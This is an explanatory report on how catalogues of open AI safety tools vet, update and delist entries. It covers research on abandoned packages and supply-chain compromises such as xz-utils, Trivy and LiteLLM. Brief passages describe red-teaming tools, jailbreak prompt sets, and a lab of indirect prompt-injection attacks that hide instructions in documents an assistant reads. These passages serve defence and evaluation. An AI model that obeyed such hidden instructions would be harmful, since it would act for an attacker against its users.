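# Who vets the vetters: trust in catalogues of open AI safety tools

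## What are catalogues of open AI safety tools, and what does a listing promise?

Open AI safety tools are programs and models that developers use to protect or test AI systems, and that anyone may download, inspect and adapt. A catalogue of these tools is a public list that briefly describes each one and links to the site where its makers publish it. Different kinds of organisations keep these lists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds and distributes free software for online safety, keeps *awesome-safety-tools*. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of common software risks, keeps the *AI Security Landscape*, which had 238 commercial entries and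 40 open-source ones in November 2026.

### Guard models, evaluation harnesses and red-teaming tools

A guard model classifies the inputs or outputs of another AI system as acceptable or not. Shieldstral, a small guard model that the French company Mistral released in 2026, has three billion parameters, reads text and images, and carries a permissive open licence. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen its own fine-tuning data and to moderate the inputs and outputs of the language models in its product Vibe. For moderation, a developer places the guard between the user and the main model. The guard checks each message first, and the application blocks whatever the guard labels unacceptable. The guard can check the main model's reply in the same way.

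An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of tests on a model and scores the answers. TrustEval, an open-source toolkit in the OECD's catalogue, generates fresh test data for each run so that a model cannot have memorised the questions. It then varies the test cases to see whether the answers stay consistent. Another AI model judges each answer, so the scores can be no more reliable than that model's judgements. TrustEval then produces a report on safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and truthfulness.

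A red-teaming tool sends hostile inputs to an AI system to find failures. According to OWASP, a user of Prompt Fuzzer enters a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a chatbot) and some configuration, and the program runs attacks against that prompt. These kinds of tool overlap. For example, ROOST lists Promptfoo under red teaming but describes it as software for automated evaluations that also includes ready-made attacks.

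### Lists, registries and hubs

A catalogue contains descriptions of tools and links to them. A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, contains the software itself. A developer can download a package with a one-line command, often along with many other packages it needs. A model hub does the same for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard shows the difference between hosting a tool and listing it. OpenAI publishes the weights on Hugging Face, where the page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* explains how to download them. ROOST's list gives the model a single line under "Classification". If OpenAI found a serious fault in the weights, it or Hugging Face could remove the files and stop further downloads from there. ROOST could only edit its line, and a developer who had already followed the link would have no reason to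 return and see the change.

Catalogue entries also tend to describe projects rather than the specific version a developer installs on a given day. The OECD's submission form requires at least one link, but a link to the project's Slack workspace is enough, and a link to the package page is optional.

Two catalogues describe OpenGuardrails differently. ROOST's list describes it as a security gateway that sits in front of OpenAI's API. The OECD's catalogue, which added its entry in November 2026, describes it as a vendor-neutral protocol for AI agents, with a benchmark that ranks detectors from different suppliers. This may be one project that changed direction or two that share a name, and a reader has to follow both links to find out.

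### The Columbia Convening's map

Closed models used over the internet usually come with some safety filtering, but a developer who downloads an open model has to assemble the filters and tests. By 2024, the available tools had become hard to survey. The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to address this problem. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports the outcome, describes a young and fast-growing field in which tools duplicate one another and often do not work together. It maps the field to help developers find tools and to show where tools are missing, so that builders and funders can direct their effort there.

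The map is a set of grids, one for each type of hazard. The columns follow the work that comes after a model's initial training: data for tuning and evaluation, the tuning itself, filtering, evaluation, and monitoring in use. Each of the main grids has a row for gaps below the tools. For child safety, that row is arguably the most useful part. The group found no open benchmark that tested a model specifically for child safety. The filters it found mostly compared files with databases of known abuse material, so they miss new and synthetic images. For general content safety, by contrast, the group found many overlapping benchmarks but no standard.

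François and colleagues call mapping and vetting a start, and do not present their map as a guarantee of quality. Citing a study by the World Privacy Forum, they warn that many tools in the OECD's catalogue use faulty or discredited methods. Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST, which began work in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. In *ROOST in Review*, a look back at that year, François (2025) similarly describes *awesome-safety-tools* as a "moving snapshot" of the field. François also reports much the same gap, with some of the most urgently needed components for child safety still not available as open source.

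A catalogue that maps the field should include weak tools, because leaving them out would make the field look emptier than it is. But developers choosing tools for a product use the same catalogue, and they want a shortlist with the weak ones already removed.

### Four questions about trust

Whoever installs a tool from a catalogue relies on several things at once, and the single word "trust" hides the differences between them. Four questions keep them apart:

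- Is the release authentic? The files should come from the project's real maintainers, the people with the right to change the project and publish its releases, and should contain what those people meant to publish.
- Is it maintained? Somebody should still be repairing faults and adapting the tool as the software around it changes.
- Are its known flaws recorded? When anyone discovers that a version is vulnerable or malicious, an advisory (a published record of the fact) should appear where developers and their scanning software will see it.
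- Does it work? A guard model should detect, and a harness should measure, what its makers say it does. The technical word for this is validity.

Evidence that a tool is authentic, maintained, free of known flaws or valid is weak evidence about the other three. Authenticity applies to a single release, and maintenance to a project over months and years. The record of known flaws can change overnight even if the software doesn't. Validity depends on the use as well as the tool. François and colleagues found that existing content filters dealt mainly with text, in English, in chatbots, so a filter that performs well there may do badly on Portuguese voice messages. They argue that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without reference to an intended use.

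Authenticity, maintenance, recorded flaws and validity matter for any package, but failures of validity are harder to notice in AI safety tools than in most software. If a date library breaks, the program crashes or prints an absurd date, and a user complains. A guard model that misses a whole class of harmful messages produces no error. The application keeps running, the log shows the messages as approved, and the developer has no reason to check. Similarly, if a red-teaming tool finds no failures because its attacks are weak, its report looks the same as one for a safe model.

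### Admission, updating and removal

The catalogues of the OECD, ROOST and OWASP differ a good deal in what their keepers undertake to do.

| | OECD | ROOST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Toolmakers, third parties, automated search of GitHub | Anyone, through a proposed change to the list | Anyone, through a web form |
| Stated check | Vetting "to ensure accuracy and objectivity" | None in the list's introduction | Review "for accuracy" |
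| Updating | Biannual review | No schedule in the introduction | Quarterly, for the published guide |
| Removal | After two years without an update | No rule in the introduction | No rule on the submission page |
| Disclaimer | Tools "not vetted or endorsed" | "Not an endorsement" | Not "an endorsement" |

ROOST promises the least. It presents *awesome-safety-tools* as an attempt to organise and map the available technology, and invites people to propose additions by pull request, which the list's maintainers accept or decline. The list includes guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard, red-teaming tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, and ROOST's own rules engine, Osprey. It also includes general-purpose software such as scikit-learn, a library for statistical learning, and RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs. Some entries include caveats, for example that Google's Content Safety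 API is not itself open source and that a spam filter is only a proof of concept.

ROOST does look into whether tools work, but not as part of the list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* credits ROOST with months of joint work that included testing the model. The model's entry in the list, which is one line long like those around it, doesn't mention this. On 10 November 2026, ROOST also launched independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. ROOST intends the research to produce, among other things, a practical guide to evaluating these tools.

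A written rule on maintenance can be simple. *Contributing to Awesome AI Safety*, the guidelines for a much smaller list, excludes projects with no commits (saved changes to the code) for 12 months or more, as well as self-promotional entries without demonstrated adoption. The guidelines include no rule on who rechecks a project after it is listed.

OWASP takes entries through a form and reviews them for accuracy. Statistics about an open-source project are optional. The one firm ground for rejection on the submission page is a short description that mentions competing products. This rule stops vendors from criticizing their rivals by name, but they can still praise their own products, and one entry in the directory includes the phrase "the industry's fastest guardrails".

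OWASP describes its landscape as a "peer-reviewed resource" with quarterly updates on the page for its published guide, *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026). The online lists look less tidy. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, a second web version, labels entries with codes from the 2023 edition of OWASP's top ten risks, although a 2025 edition exists and the main directory offers it as a filter. One company's product appears there at least four times with identical text, possibly because the page repeats entries under each stage of development.

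OWASP has separate criteria for evaluating AI red-teaming vendors and tools, which Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes. The criteria exist because many buyers cannot judge the validity of a supplier's tests. They cannot tell whether the supplier can test how a real system behaves or merely runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, which are messages meant to make a model break its safety rules. OWASP does not mention the criteria on the page where vendors apply for a listing.

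### What the OECD vets

The OECD makes the most specific promise of the three organisations, but nearly withdraws it on the same page. In the catalogue's FAQ, it says that the OECD Secretariat, its permanent staff, "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". At the foot of the page, it says that the tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

The two sentences have different objects, which suggests that staff check what the submitter wrote but not the tool itself. The submission form fits this reading. On it, the OECD promises to vet "your submission" before publication. It asks for a description of at most 80 words, a link, categories and the contributor's relation to the tool, but not for test results, so staff who wanted to judge the tool would have to start from scratch.

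But in a third statement, on a page of disclosures about the catalogue, the OECD writes that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of information from third parties, which includes the tool descriptions. So distinguishing descriptions from tools does not reconcile the statements, because the Secretariat is supposed to vet the descriptions for accuracy.

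All three statements can still be true if "vetting" means an editor's reading. An editor can check whether the link opens, whether the category fits, and whether the text agrees with the project's own web page. That last check is not independent verification, because the submitter wrote both texts. The entries give this interpretation some support, since someone at the OECD does seem to attend to objectivity, at least in tone. The entries share an even, restrained style, and several contain reservations that a marketing department would be unlikely to volunteer. The entry for xsoft comply, a Korean record-keeping kit, states that it is an early-stage product and does not certify compliance. The entry for an unofficial checklist based on an OWASP risk list states that OWASP has not endorsed it.

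Accuracy is harder, since the most important claim in any description is about what the tool does. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, which the OECD listed in November 2026, is a test environment for attacks that hide instructions in documents an AI assistant will read. An editor can confirm its open licence in a minute, but has to open the code to confirm that it has five attacks and four defences. The entry also states that a script separates attempted attacks from successful harm. The only way to confirm that is to run the lab and compare the script's results with what the assistant did, so checking this part of the description means vetting the tool itself. Unless the catalogue's staff do that, they cannot answer for the accuracy of the claim that matters most to a buyer.

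The safest reading is that, by listing a tool, the OECD promises a neutral summary that a staff member has looked over. It does not promise that the tool is valid, nor does it commit to checking whether a release is authentic or what flaws others have found in it.

Some entries have no submitter because the OECD also runs an automated search that finds AI-related projects on GitHub and adds those above a popularity threshold to the catalogue as technical tools. ChatGPT then labels each tool with the OECD AI principles it serves, its purpose, its stage of development and its intended users. The OECD uses ChatGPT in the same way to label metrics that it finds through Papers with Code, a database that links research papers to their software. It says that the labels are then reviewed, but does not name the reviewer or give an error rate. If ChatGPT files a fairness test under robustness, people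 who search by purpose for a fairness test will miss it, and people who need a robustness test may waste time on it.

The OECD does make a commitment about maintenance. It encourages organisations to update their entries in a biannual review, and says it will remove any initiative that goes two years without an update. ROOST and OWASP offer nothing comparable in their instructions to contributors. But it is unclear what the OECD counts as an update. If editing the entry is enough, a company can keep an abandoned tool in the catalogue by filling in a form every other year. If the tool itself has to change, somebody must monitor the repositories, and a small, finished program that needs no changes would be removed. It is also unclear who would update an entry that came from the automated search. Either way, a project could stay listed for most of two years after losing its last maintainer.

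A tool's upload date doesn't indicate its age either. The OECD lists 12 October 2026 as the upload date for TrustLLM, an evaluation toolkit that its makers presented at a conference in 2024.

Vendors claim more for a listing than the catalogues' disclaimers support. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, described several of its tools as "accepted" by the OECD and introduced them as "the approved tools". The red-teaming company Mindgard wrote in a press release that inclusion in an OWASP guide "reinforces its position as a pioneer in AI security".

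### A catalogue inside the catalogue

On 12 November 2026 the OECD added an entry for TrustedMCP, itself an online directory of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools and data. Unlike the OECD, TrustedMCP grades what it lists. Each server receives a mark from A to D based on four public checks: authentication, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and transport safety. The listing also shows the first issue to fix. Developers can fetch the grades through a free programming interface, or install an MCP server that checks their own configuration.

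Two of these checks correspond to the questions above about maintenance and known flaws. The OECD's entry does not define "authentication", which in computer security normally refers to whether a server makes its callers prove who they are, not whether the release is authentic. Transport safety presumably concerns the protection of data on its way to and from the server. No check covers whether the server does what it is supposed to do.

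A developer who reaches an MCP server by this route has passed through two lists, the OECD's catalogue and TrustedMCP's. The OECD states in a disclaimer that it has not vetted TrustedMCP, but visitors may well trust the grades more because they found them through an intergovernmental website. The grades may deserve that trust, though the OECD's entry contains no evidence either way. Other graders' results show that an A depends heavily on who awards it.

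SpiderRating's *We Rated 5,928 MCP Servers. Zero Scored an A* reports no A grades and an average score of 4.81 out of 10. Sentinel, another grader, gave an A to 26 of the 28 servers it examined. The security vendor PointGuard AI headlined its results *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use*. These results need not conflict, because Sentinel chose the most-installed servers, which may well be better, and each grader has its own method. SpiderRating reserves its A for scores of 9 and above, and reports that it corrected a 14 per cent false-positive rate after manually auditing its F grades. The OECD's entry for TrustedMCP gives no grade cut-offs or error rate.

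## What happens when a listed tool loses its maintainers?

Open-source maintainers often stop work because they change jobs, have a baby or lose interest, and frequently nobody takes over. The software stays online and installs as before, so users may not notice that repairs have stopped. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from npm, which is much older and larger than the field of AI safety tools.

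### How common abandonment is

In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues followed npm's widely used packages from January 2015 to December 2020. They started with the 36,164 packages that had 10,000 or more downloads in at least one month, then dropped those that shared a repository with others or had too little activity to judge, which left 28,100.

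A package counted as abandoned if its maintainers had given explicit notice or if work on it had stopped. To give notice, the maintainers could archive the repository on GitHub, which makes it read-only and adds a banner, or put a badge or statement in the README, the project's front page. Work counted as stopped if the package had at least two years with ten or more contributions each, followed by two years with none.

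By these definitions, maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the packages, or about 15 per cent. The abandoned packages had a similar range of downloads and GitHub stars to the rest, so developers could not have avoided them by choosing popular ones.

The true share is probably higher, because Miller and colleagues preferred to miss some cases rather than count active projects as abandoned. The activity definition requires a sharp drop followed by two years without commits, so it misses projects that fade over several years and those with even one stray commit in the two years. The team tried allowing a few commits a year, but this caught too many finished packages whose maintainers still made occasional repairs. The definition also needs two years of records on each side of the drop, so in a six-year window it can only find packages that went quiet in the middle two years. A package that went quiet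 in 2020 counts only if somebody posted a notice somewhere other than a personal blog.

At the npm rate, about one of the 40 open-source entries in OWASP's landscape would lose its maintainers each year. But AI safety tools are young, and young projects are abandoned at a higher rate. Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, studied 403,048 libraries in Maven, a package registry for Java. They counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the last two years of their data. Of the libraries created between 2015 and 2021, roughly a quarter were abandoned within a year and 40 to 48 per cent within two. Their sample includes many obscure libraries that no catalogue would list, so I expect the rate for listed safety tools to fall between the Maven and npm figures.

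### What users do about it

In a large sample from GitHub, Miller and colleagues also found 2,288 projects that directly used a package when its maintenance ended and were still active afterwards. By September 2023, only 419 of them (18 per cent) had removed the package, after 13.5 months on average. Developers responded to ordinary updates at about the same rate, 17 per cent, whereas 44 per cent installed security patches. These comparisons leave out projects that update automatically. Developers seem to treat abandonment as a routine chore, and many projects adopted packages after their maintainers had left.

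At any given moment, a project still using an abandoned package was 1.58 times as likely to remove it if the maintainers had posted an explicit notice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98), controlling for the project's age, size and activity, among other things. The effect is useful but modest. If 15 per cent of projects would have removed a silently abandoned package by a certain date, the ratio implies that about 23 per cent would have removed one with a notice (1 − 0.85^1.58 ≈ 0.23).

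Part of the difference comes from when Miller and colleagues started counting. For a silent package, they counted from the last commit, when nobody outside the project could have known that it was the last. So the ratio partly reflects how late users of silent packages learn that the package has been abandoned. A catalogue could shorten that delay. Common dependency tools such as Dependabot alert developers to updates and vulnerabilities but not to abandonment, and projects that used such tools were not significantly more likely to remove an abandoned package.

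Lack of guidance is another reason for slow responses. For *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023) interviewed 33 developers who had dealt with abandoned packages in JavaScript, Python or PHP. Some had prepared by monitoring their dependencies or by confining each one to a small part of their code so it would be easier to replace. Others doubted that preparation was worth the effort. Once a package was abandoned, developers typically asked around for an alternative, switched to it if there was one, or copied the abandoned code and maintained it themselves.

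Many developers have worked out how to replace an abandoned tool by trial and error, although others had already faced the same problem. A migration guide would save everyone else time, but each developer has a reason to wait for somebody else to write it. Social scientists call this the volunteer's dilemma. A catalogue already groups tools by function, so the people who run it are well placed to suggest a replacement.

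Developers rarely post a notice when they stop maintaining a package. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) identified 103,733 inactive Python packages but found a written notice for only 1,596 of them. In its surveys, 75.4 per cent of the developers of inactive packages had no plans to post a notice, while 89.5 per cent of users wanted one. Developers cited lack of time and uncertainty about how to post a notice, and often did not know how many people used their package. Python's registry had no official way to mark a whole package as deprecated at the time.

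Two thirds of users were still unaware of a posted notice after six months, mainly because they rarely checked on their dependencies. Only 8.7 per cent of the notices suggested an alternative. However, Zhong and colleagues found that packages with a notice gained fewer new dependents than packages that were merely inactive. This matters for catalogues because most of their readers have not yet chosen a tool.

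### Abandoned or finished?

A silent project may simply be finished, and a rule that removes silent projects would then punish good work.

The Maven data give a rough idea of how often a two-year rule would be wrong. Hasan and colleagues report that only 6.6 per cent of their libraries ever had a gap of more than two years between releases, and conclude that a silent library is very unlikely to return. But that figure is a share of all libraries, including those that never went silent. About 26,600 libraries came back, while 206,768 were silent at the end of the study. So of the libraries that ever went silent for two years, around 12 per cent later made another release. That is a small minority, but a catalogue with a two-year rule would have removed them too soon. Some of the others may also have worked well without another release.

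Earlier warning signs are weaker. Hasan and colleagues divided each library's life into quarters and compared the release rate in each. The most common pattern among abandoned libraries was a fast start, a slower second quarter, and then nothing until one last release. But only 5.7 per cent of abandoned libraries followed it, as did 2.8 per cent of active ones. Some libraries had a burst of releases shortly before they were abandoned, so recent activity doesn't guarantee continued maintenance either.

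Whether silence matters depends on what the software does and who uses it. Miller, He and colleagues, in *Designing Abandabot*, interviewed 22 open-source maintainers about which abandoned dependencies would hurt their projects. Four considerations came up repeatedly:

- how deeply the project relies on the package's code
- whether good alternatives exist
- how important the package's function is
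- how much outside change forces the package to keep evolving

The maintainers' examples show that how much upkeep a package needs depends partly on how often the software it works with changes. The package left-pad, which adds characters to the start of a piece of text, could go without maintenance for years, but a plug-in that reads TypeScript code needs an update whenever the TypeScript language changes.

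Miller and colleagues built these considerations into a language-model classifier that reads a project's code and predicts whether losing a dependency would matter. In a survey of 124 maintainers, the classifier's agreement with their judgements was 0.68 before they saw its reasoning and 0.84 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with an answer they have just read. The maintainers rated outside change as by far the least useful of the four considerations, perhaps because the idea was unfamiliar.

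For most AI safety tools, the most important effect of losing maintainers may be that the tool stops keeping up with new attacks. A guard model has to recognise attacks that people invented after its training, and a red-teaming tool has to send attacks that current models have not already learned to resist. Without updates, either one still runs but covers a shrinking share of attacks. The argument that an unmaintained tool may simply be finished works better for fixed test sets such as HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from the Center for AI Safety that researchers use to compare automated attacks. If the requests changed every month, nobody could compare this year's results with last year's. Even so, a fixed test loses value once its questions end up in training data.

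### What became of individual safety tools

Counterfit, Microsoft's tool for attacking machine-learning systems, is an example of a tool that stopped being updated without a notice. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, its last code change as of March 2025 was on 4 October 2023, and ten public lists still included it. ROOST's *awesome-safety-tools* still listed it in April 2026. That month, Counterfit's README did not mention the end of maintenance and still included the words "stay tuned for updates" for users of Windows and macOS. The names of its text attacks include years, none later than 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A developer who ran them against a chatbot today would learn very little about jailbreaks.

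Protect AI, a security company, left clearer notices about Rebuff, its tool for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. AppSecSanta, a website that reviews security tools, reports that the last release came out in January 2024 and that the company archived the repository in May 2025. Good First Issue's *protectai/rebuff* dates the last code change to 7 August 2024. In May 2026, the documentation of LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications, still explained how to install Rebuff. A month later, Rebuff's page on PyPI still offered the installation command, along with a warning that the tool was only a prototype.

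LLM Guard was Protect AI's larger toolkit, with 15 scanners for a model's inputs and 20 for its outputs. Its last release dates from May 2025. The repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the competing vendor Grepture. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI told users it no longer maintained the project or its models on Hugging Face. The package still installs. Ben has a product to sell, but the post explains the danger well. Companies keep introducing new formats for passwords and access keys, and a leaked-key scanner that is no longer updated will not recognise them.

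Cankurt's own page, part of AppSecSanta, shows how a catalogue can handle this, with a "Deprecated" label, an explanation and two suggested replacements. But the older text underneath still recommends LLM Guard to readers who need to work offline, so somebody who skips to the comparison could choose it.

A group of outside developers now offers a copy called LLM Guard Rails, which they describe as actively maintained. They report fixing a 2026 vulnerability by upgrading a dependency, which nobody can do in the archived original. Switching to the copy may be the easiest option for users, but it means trusting new people. That trust can be misplaced, as it was when event-stream's author handed the npm package to a volunteer, who then used it to distribute malicious code.

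LLM Canary, another entry in ROOST's list, tests models against OWASP's top ten risks. Its makers describe it as designed to keep up with the latest threats, and OWASP has since revised the list behind the tests. ROOST's entries for LLM Canary and HarmBench omit the date of the last change, so readers have to visit the projects to see whether anyone still works on them.

### When a company buys the toolmaker

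Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, announced that it intended to acquire Protect AI, according to a banner on Protect AI's *Posts from 2024*. Ben attributes the end of LLM Guard to a shift in priorities after the purchase. That is plausible, but the purchase cannot fully explain why work on Protect AI's tools ended, because work on Rebuff had stopped by August 2024, while the company was still independent.

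When OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that their tool would remain open source and continue to support models from many providers. They reported that 130,000 developers used it each month. OpenAI announced that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that work in companies. The founders' promise has no end date, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of staffing. A catalogue could record both the change of owner and the promise, so that readers can later check whether the promise was kept.

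Users need early notice that a test suite is being discontinued, and OpenAI's handling of its hosted Evals product shows what a useful notice contains. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told users that it was winding the product down and recommended Promptfoo instead. Its guide explains step by step how to rebuild an evaluation, warns that scores may differ between the two systems, and advises users to check any model-graded test before relying on it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in recommending a tool it was buying, but users at least knew where to go next.

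### How long could a dead tool stay listed?

The OECD removes entries from its catalogue after two years without an update, and the catalogue's keepers encourage a biannual review. Suppose that "biannual" means every six months, that reviewers check the tool's code rather than its catalogue entry, and that the maintainers leave on the day of their last change. The tool then becomes removable after 24 months but stays listed until the next review, so it is removed 24 to 30 months after the maintainers leave, or 27 months on average.

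A catalogue that checks every six months for tools with no updates in 24 months will catch an abandoned tool 24 to 30 months after its last update. Monthly reviews would only shorten this delay to 24 to 25 months. Keeping the six-monthly reviews but using the 12-month limit in *Contributing to Awesome AI Safety* would shorten it to 12 to 18 months, though this would also catch more projects that are finished and no longer need updates. If edits to the catalogue entry count as updates, the delay has no upper limit, because each edit restarts the count.

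The table shows how the two-year rule would apply to three of the tools above if reviews took place on 1 January and 1 July. The results hold only if nobody changed the code after the last recorded date. For LLM Guard, that date comes from the software directory DEV.co.

| Tool | Last recorded change | Two years of silence end | Removal at next review | Repository archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
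| Counterfit | 4 October 2023 | 4 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No notice in README |
| Rebuff | 7 August 2024 | 7 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | May 2025 |
| LLM Guard | 15 December 2025 | 15 December 2027 | 1 January 2028 | July 2026 |

Rebuff would have stayed listed for about 20 months after Protect AI archived it, and LLM Guard for nearly 18. If the reviewers counted releases instead of code changes, they would remove LLM Guard in July 2027, six months earlier.

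If maintainers post a notice on the day they stop work, the catalogue no longer needs the 24-month wait. Even if its keepers only look for notices at their six-monthly reviews, the delay falls to six months at most. GitHub's archive flag is public and machine-readable, so a script could check it every night and label the entry the next morning.

But such a script would have missed Counterfit, and Zhong and colleagues' survey suggests that most departing maintainers will leave no notice. A catalogue therefore also needs a rule for tools whose maintainers leave without saying so. CRAN, the package registry for the R language, relies on tests instead of notices and archives packages that fail its automated checks, though a guard model can pass a test of whether it runs and still miss every new attack. The easiest improvement is to print the date of the last code change beside each entry. A catalogue's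 editors can write "last changed October 2023" without deciding whether Counterfit is abandoned or finished, and a developer who wants to test a chatbot can draw the right conclusion from the date.

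## How does malicious code get into tools that people already trust?

A developer can see from a recent code change that somebody is working on a tool, but the date doesn't show who made the change or what they changed. Attackers have good reason to prefer an active project to a neglected one, because more of its users install each new release.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble a popular package's, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). An attacker can reach far more people by adding malicious code to a package that already has users. There are three main ways to do this. The attacker can become a maintainer, either by earning the position or by taking over from somebody who wants to leave. They can steal the credentials that a maintainer uses to publish. Or they can add the code to one of the tool's dependencies.

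### Strangers who became maintainers

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small npm package for handling streams of data. He had stopped using it long before 2018, but it still had around two million downloads a week. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to maintain it, Tarr handed over the right to publish. The new maintainer made several harmless-looking releases in September 2018, one of which added a dependency called flatmap-stream. In early October, a new version of flatmap-stream included code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet application.

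The code did nothing in other applications, so nobody complained for about six weeks. But it used an outdated function, which made unrelated programs print a warning. A student, Ayrton Sparling, traced the warning to its source and reported it on 20 November.

The attack on xz-utils took much longer to prepare. Nearly every Linux system includes these compression tools, which Lasse Collin maintained alone in his spare time. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. In 2022, several other accounts with almost no history complained about slow progress and urged Collin to add another maintainer. Jia Tan got the position and was soon publishing releases. The release of February 2024 contained a hidden back door into the remote login service of some Linux servers. Part of it was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would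 normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He investigated and published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release and before most Linux distributions had added it to their stable versions.

### How attackers took over Trivy

Credential theft is faster because the thief doesn't have to win anyone's trust. In March 2026, one theft led to another across several projects, starting with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish each release.

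*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company that makes Trivy, describes how the attack on Trivy began. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole an access token, which works like a password for software. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some, so the attackers could still get in.

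On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4. They also tampered with Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made component that runs the scanner in other projects' pipelines. Projects usually request such a component by its version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough rights over the repository can move a tag, and the attackers moved 76 of the action's 77 tags to malicious code. Projects that had used the same version for years received the malicious code without changing anything.

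The attackers copied the original authors' names, dates and messages onto their replacements. The malicious code collected credentials from the pipeline and then let the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team identified the attack about three hours after it began, but the altered action remained available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions as container images.

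### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Giskard

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. It has 15 to 20 million installs in a typical week. Its build pipeline used Trivy for security scanning, and a malicious version of Trivy stole the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses in the pipeline of LiteLLM, the company they run. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could pick up a malicious one. All its steps shared one environment, which let Trivy read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets were long-lived, so the thieves could use them days later. In *LiteLLM supply chain compromise*, Dora and Berenstein (2026) add that LiteLLM did not replace its credentials after the attack on Trivy. Aqua Security had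 published guidance for users on 20 March, four days before the thieves used the stolen secrets.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's source code on GitHub remained clean throughout, so an audit of the repository would not have found the malicious code. The one visible clue was that GitHub had no release with either version number.

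The attack came to light because of a bug in the malware. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records the discovery from an engineer's perspective. At 10:58, a plug-in in the engineer's code editor needed LiteLLM and downloaded version 1.82.8. The malware was supposed to steal credentials quietly, but it kept starting new copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had severely slowed the laptop. The engineer restarted the machine and investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code first concluded that the suspicious commands were harmless and probably its own. The engineer pressed it to keep looking, and it found the malicious file at 11:40.

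Version 1.82.7 didn't have this bug. It had been available for 13 minutes longer, but FutureSearch's public warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), did not include it until an update at 12:30.

A catalogue of AI safety tools might well list the next tools in the chain. Giskard makes open-source software for testing AI models and agents, and some of its packages need LiteLLM. Anyone who installed those packages that day could have received the malware through a transitive dependency, a package installed only because another package needs it. Dora and Berenstein, who work at Giskard, name three affected installation options: the language-model edition of the main package, *giskard-agents* and *giskard-checks*. LangWatch gives a similar warning about its own library, *langwatch-scenario*, in *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026).

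Giskard's own publishing process was more secure than LiteLLM's. It kept no long-lived PyPI credential, isolated the steps of its pipeline, and fixed the exact versions of the components it used there. None of this protected its open-source users, because the malicious code was in a package that Giskard did not publish. Attackers can also put malicious code directly into a safety tool, as they did with a release of Guardrails AI.

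### How long were the malicious versions available?

Anyone who installed LiteLLM on 24 March needed to know when PyPI had quarantined it, blocking further installs, but the published times differ by more than two and a half hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes after the first upload, or roughly 11:20 UTC. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 11:25, and Dora and Berenstein give about 14:00. PyPI itself gives an exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, which puts the quarantine at 13:11 if counted from the first upload at 10:39.

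PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. At 11:58 the FutureSearch engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container and found the malicious file inside, which would have been impossible if the quarantine had begun at 11:25. PyPI also puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counted from 10:39, that is 11:58, when the engineer emailed PyPI's security team.

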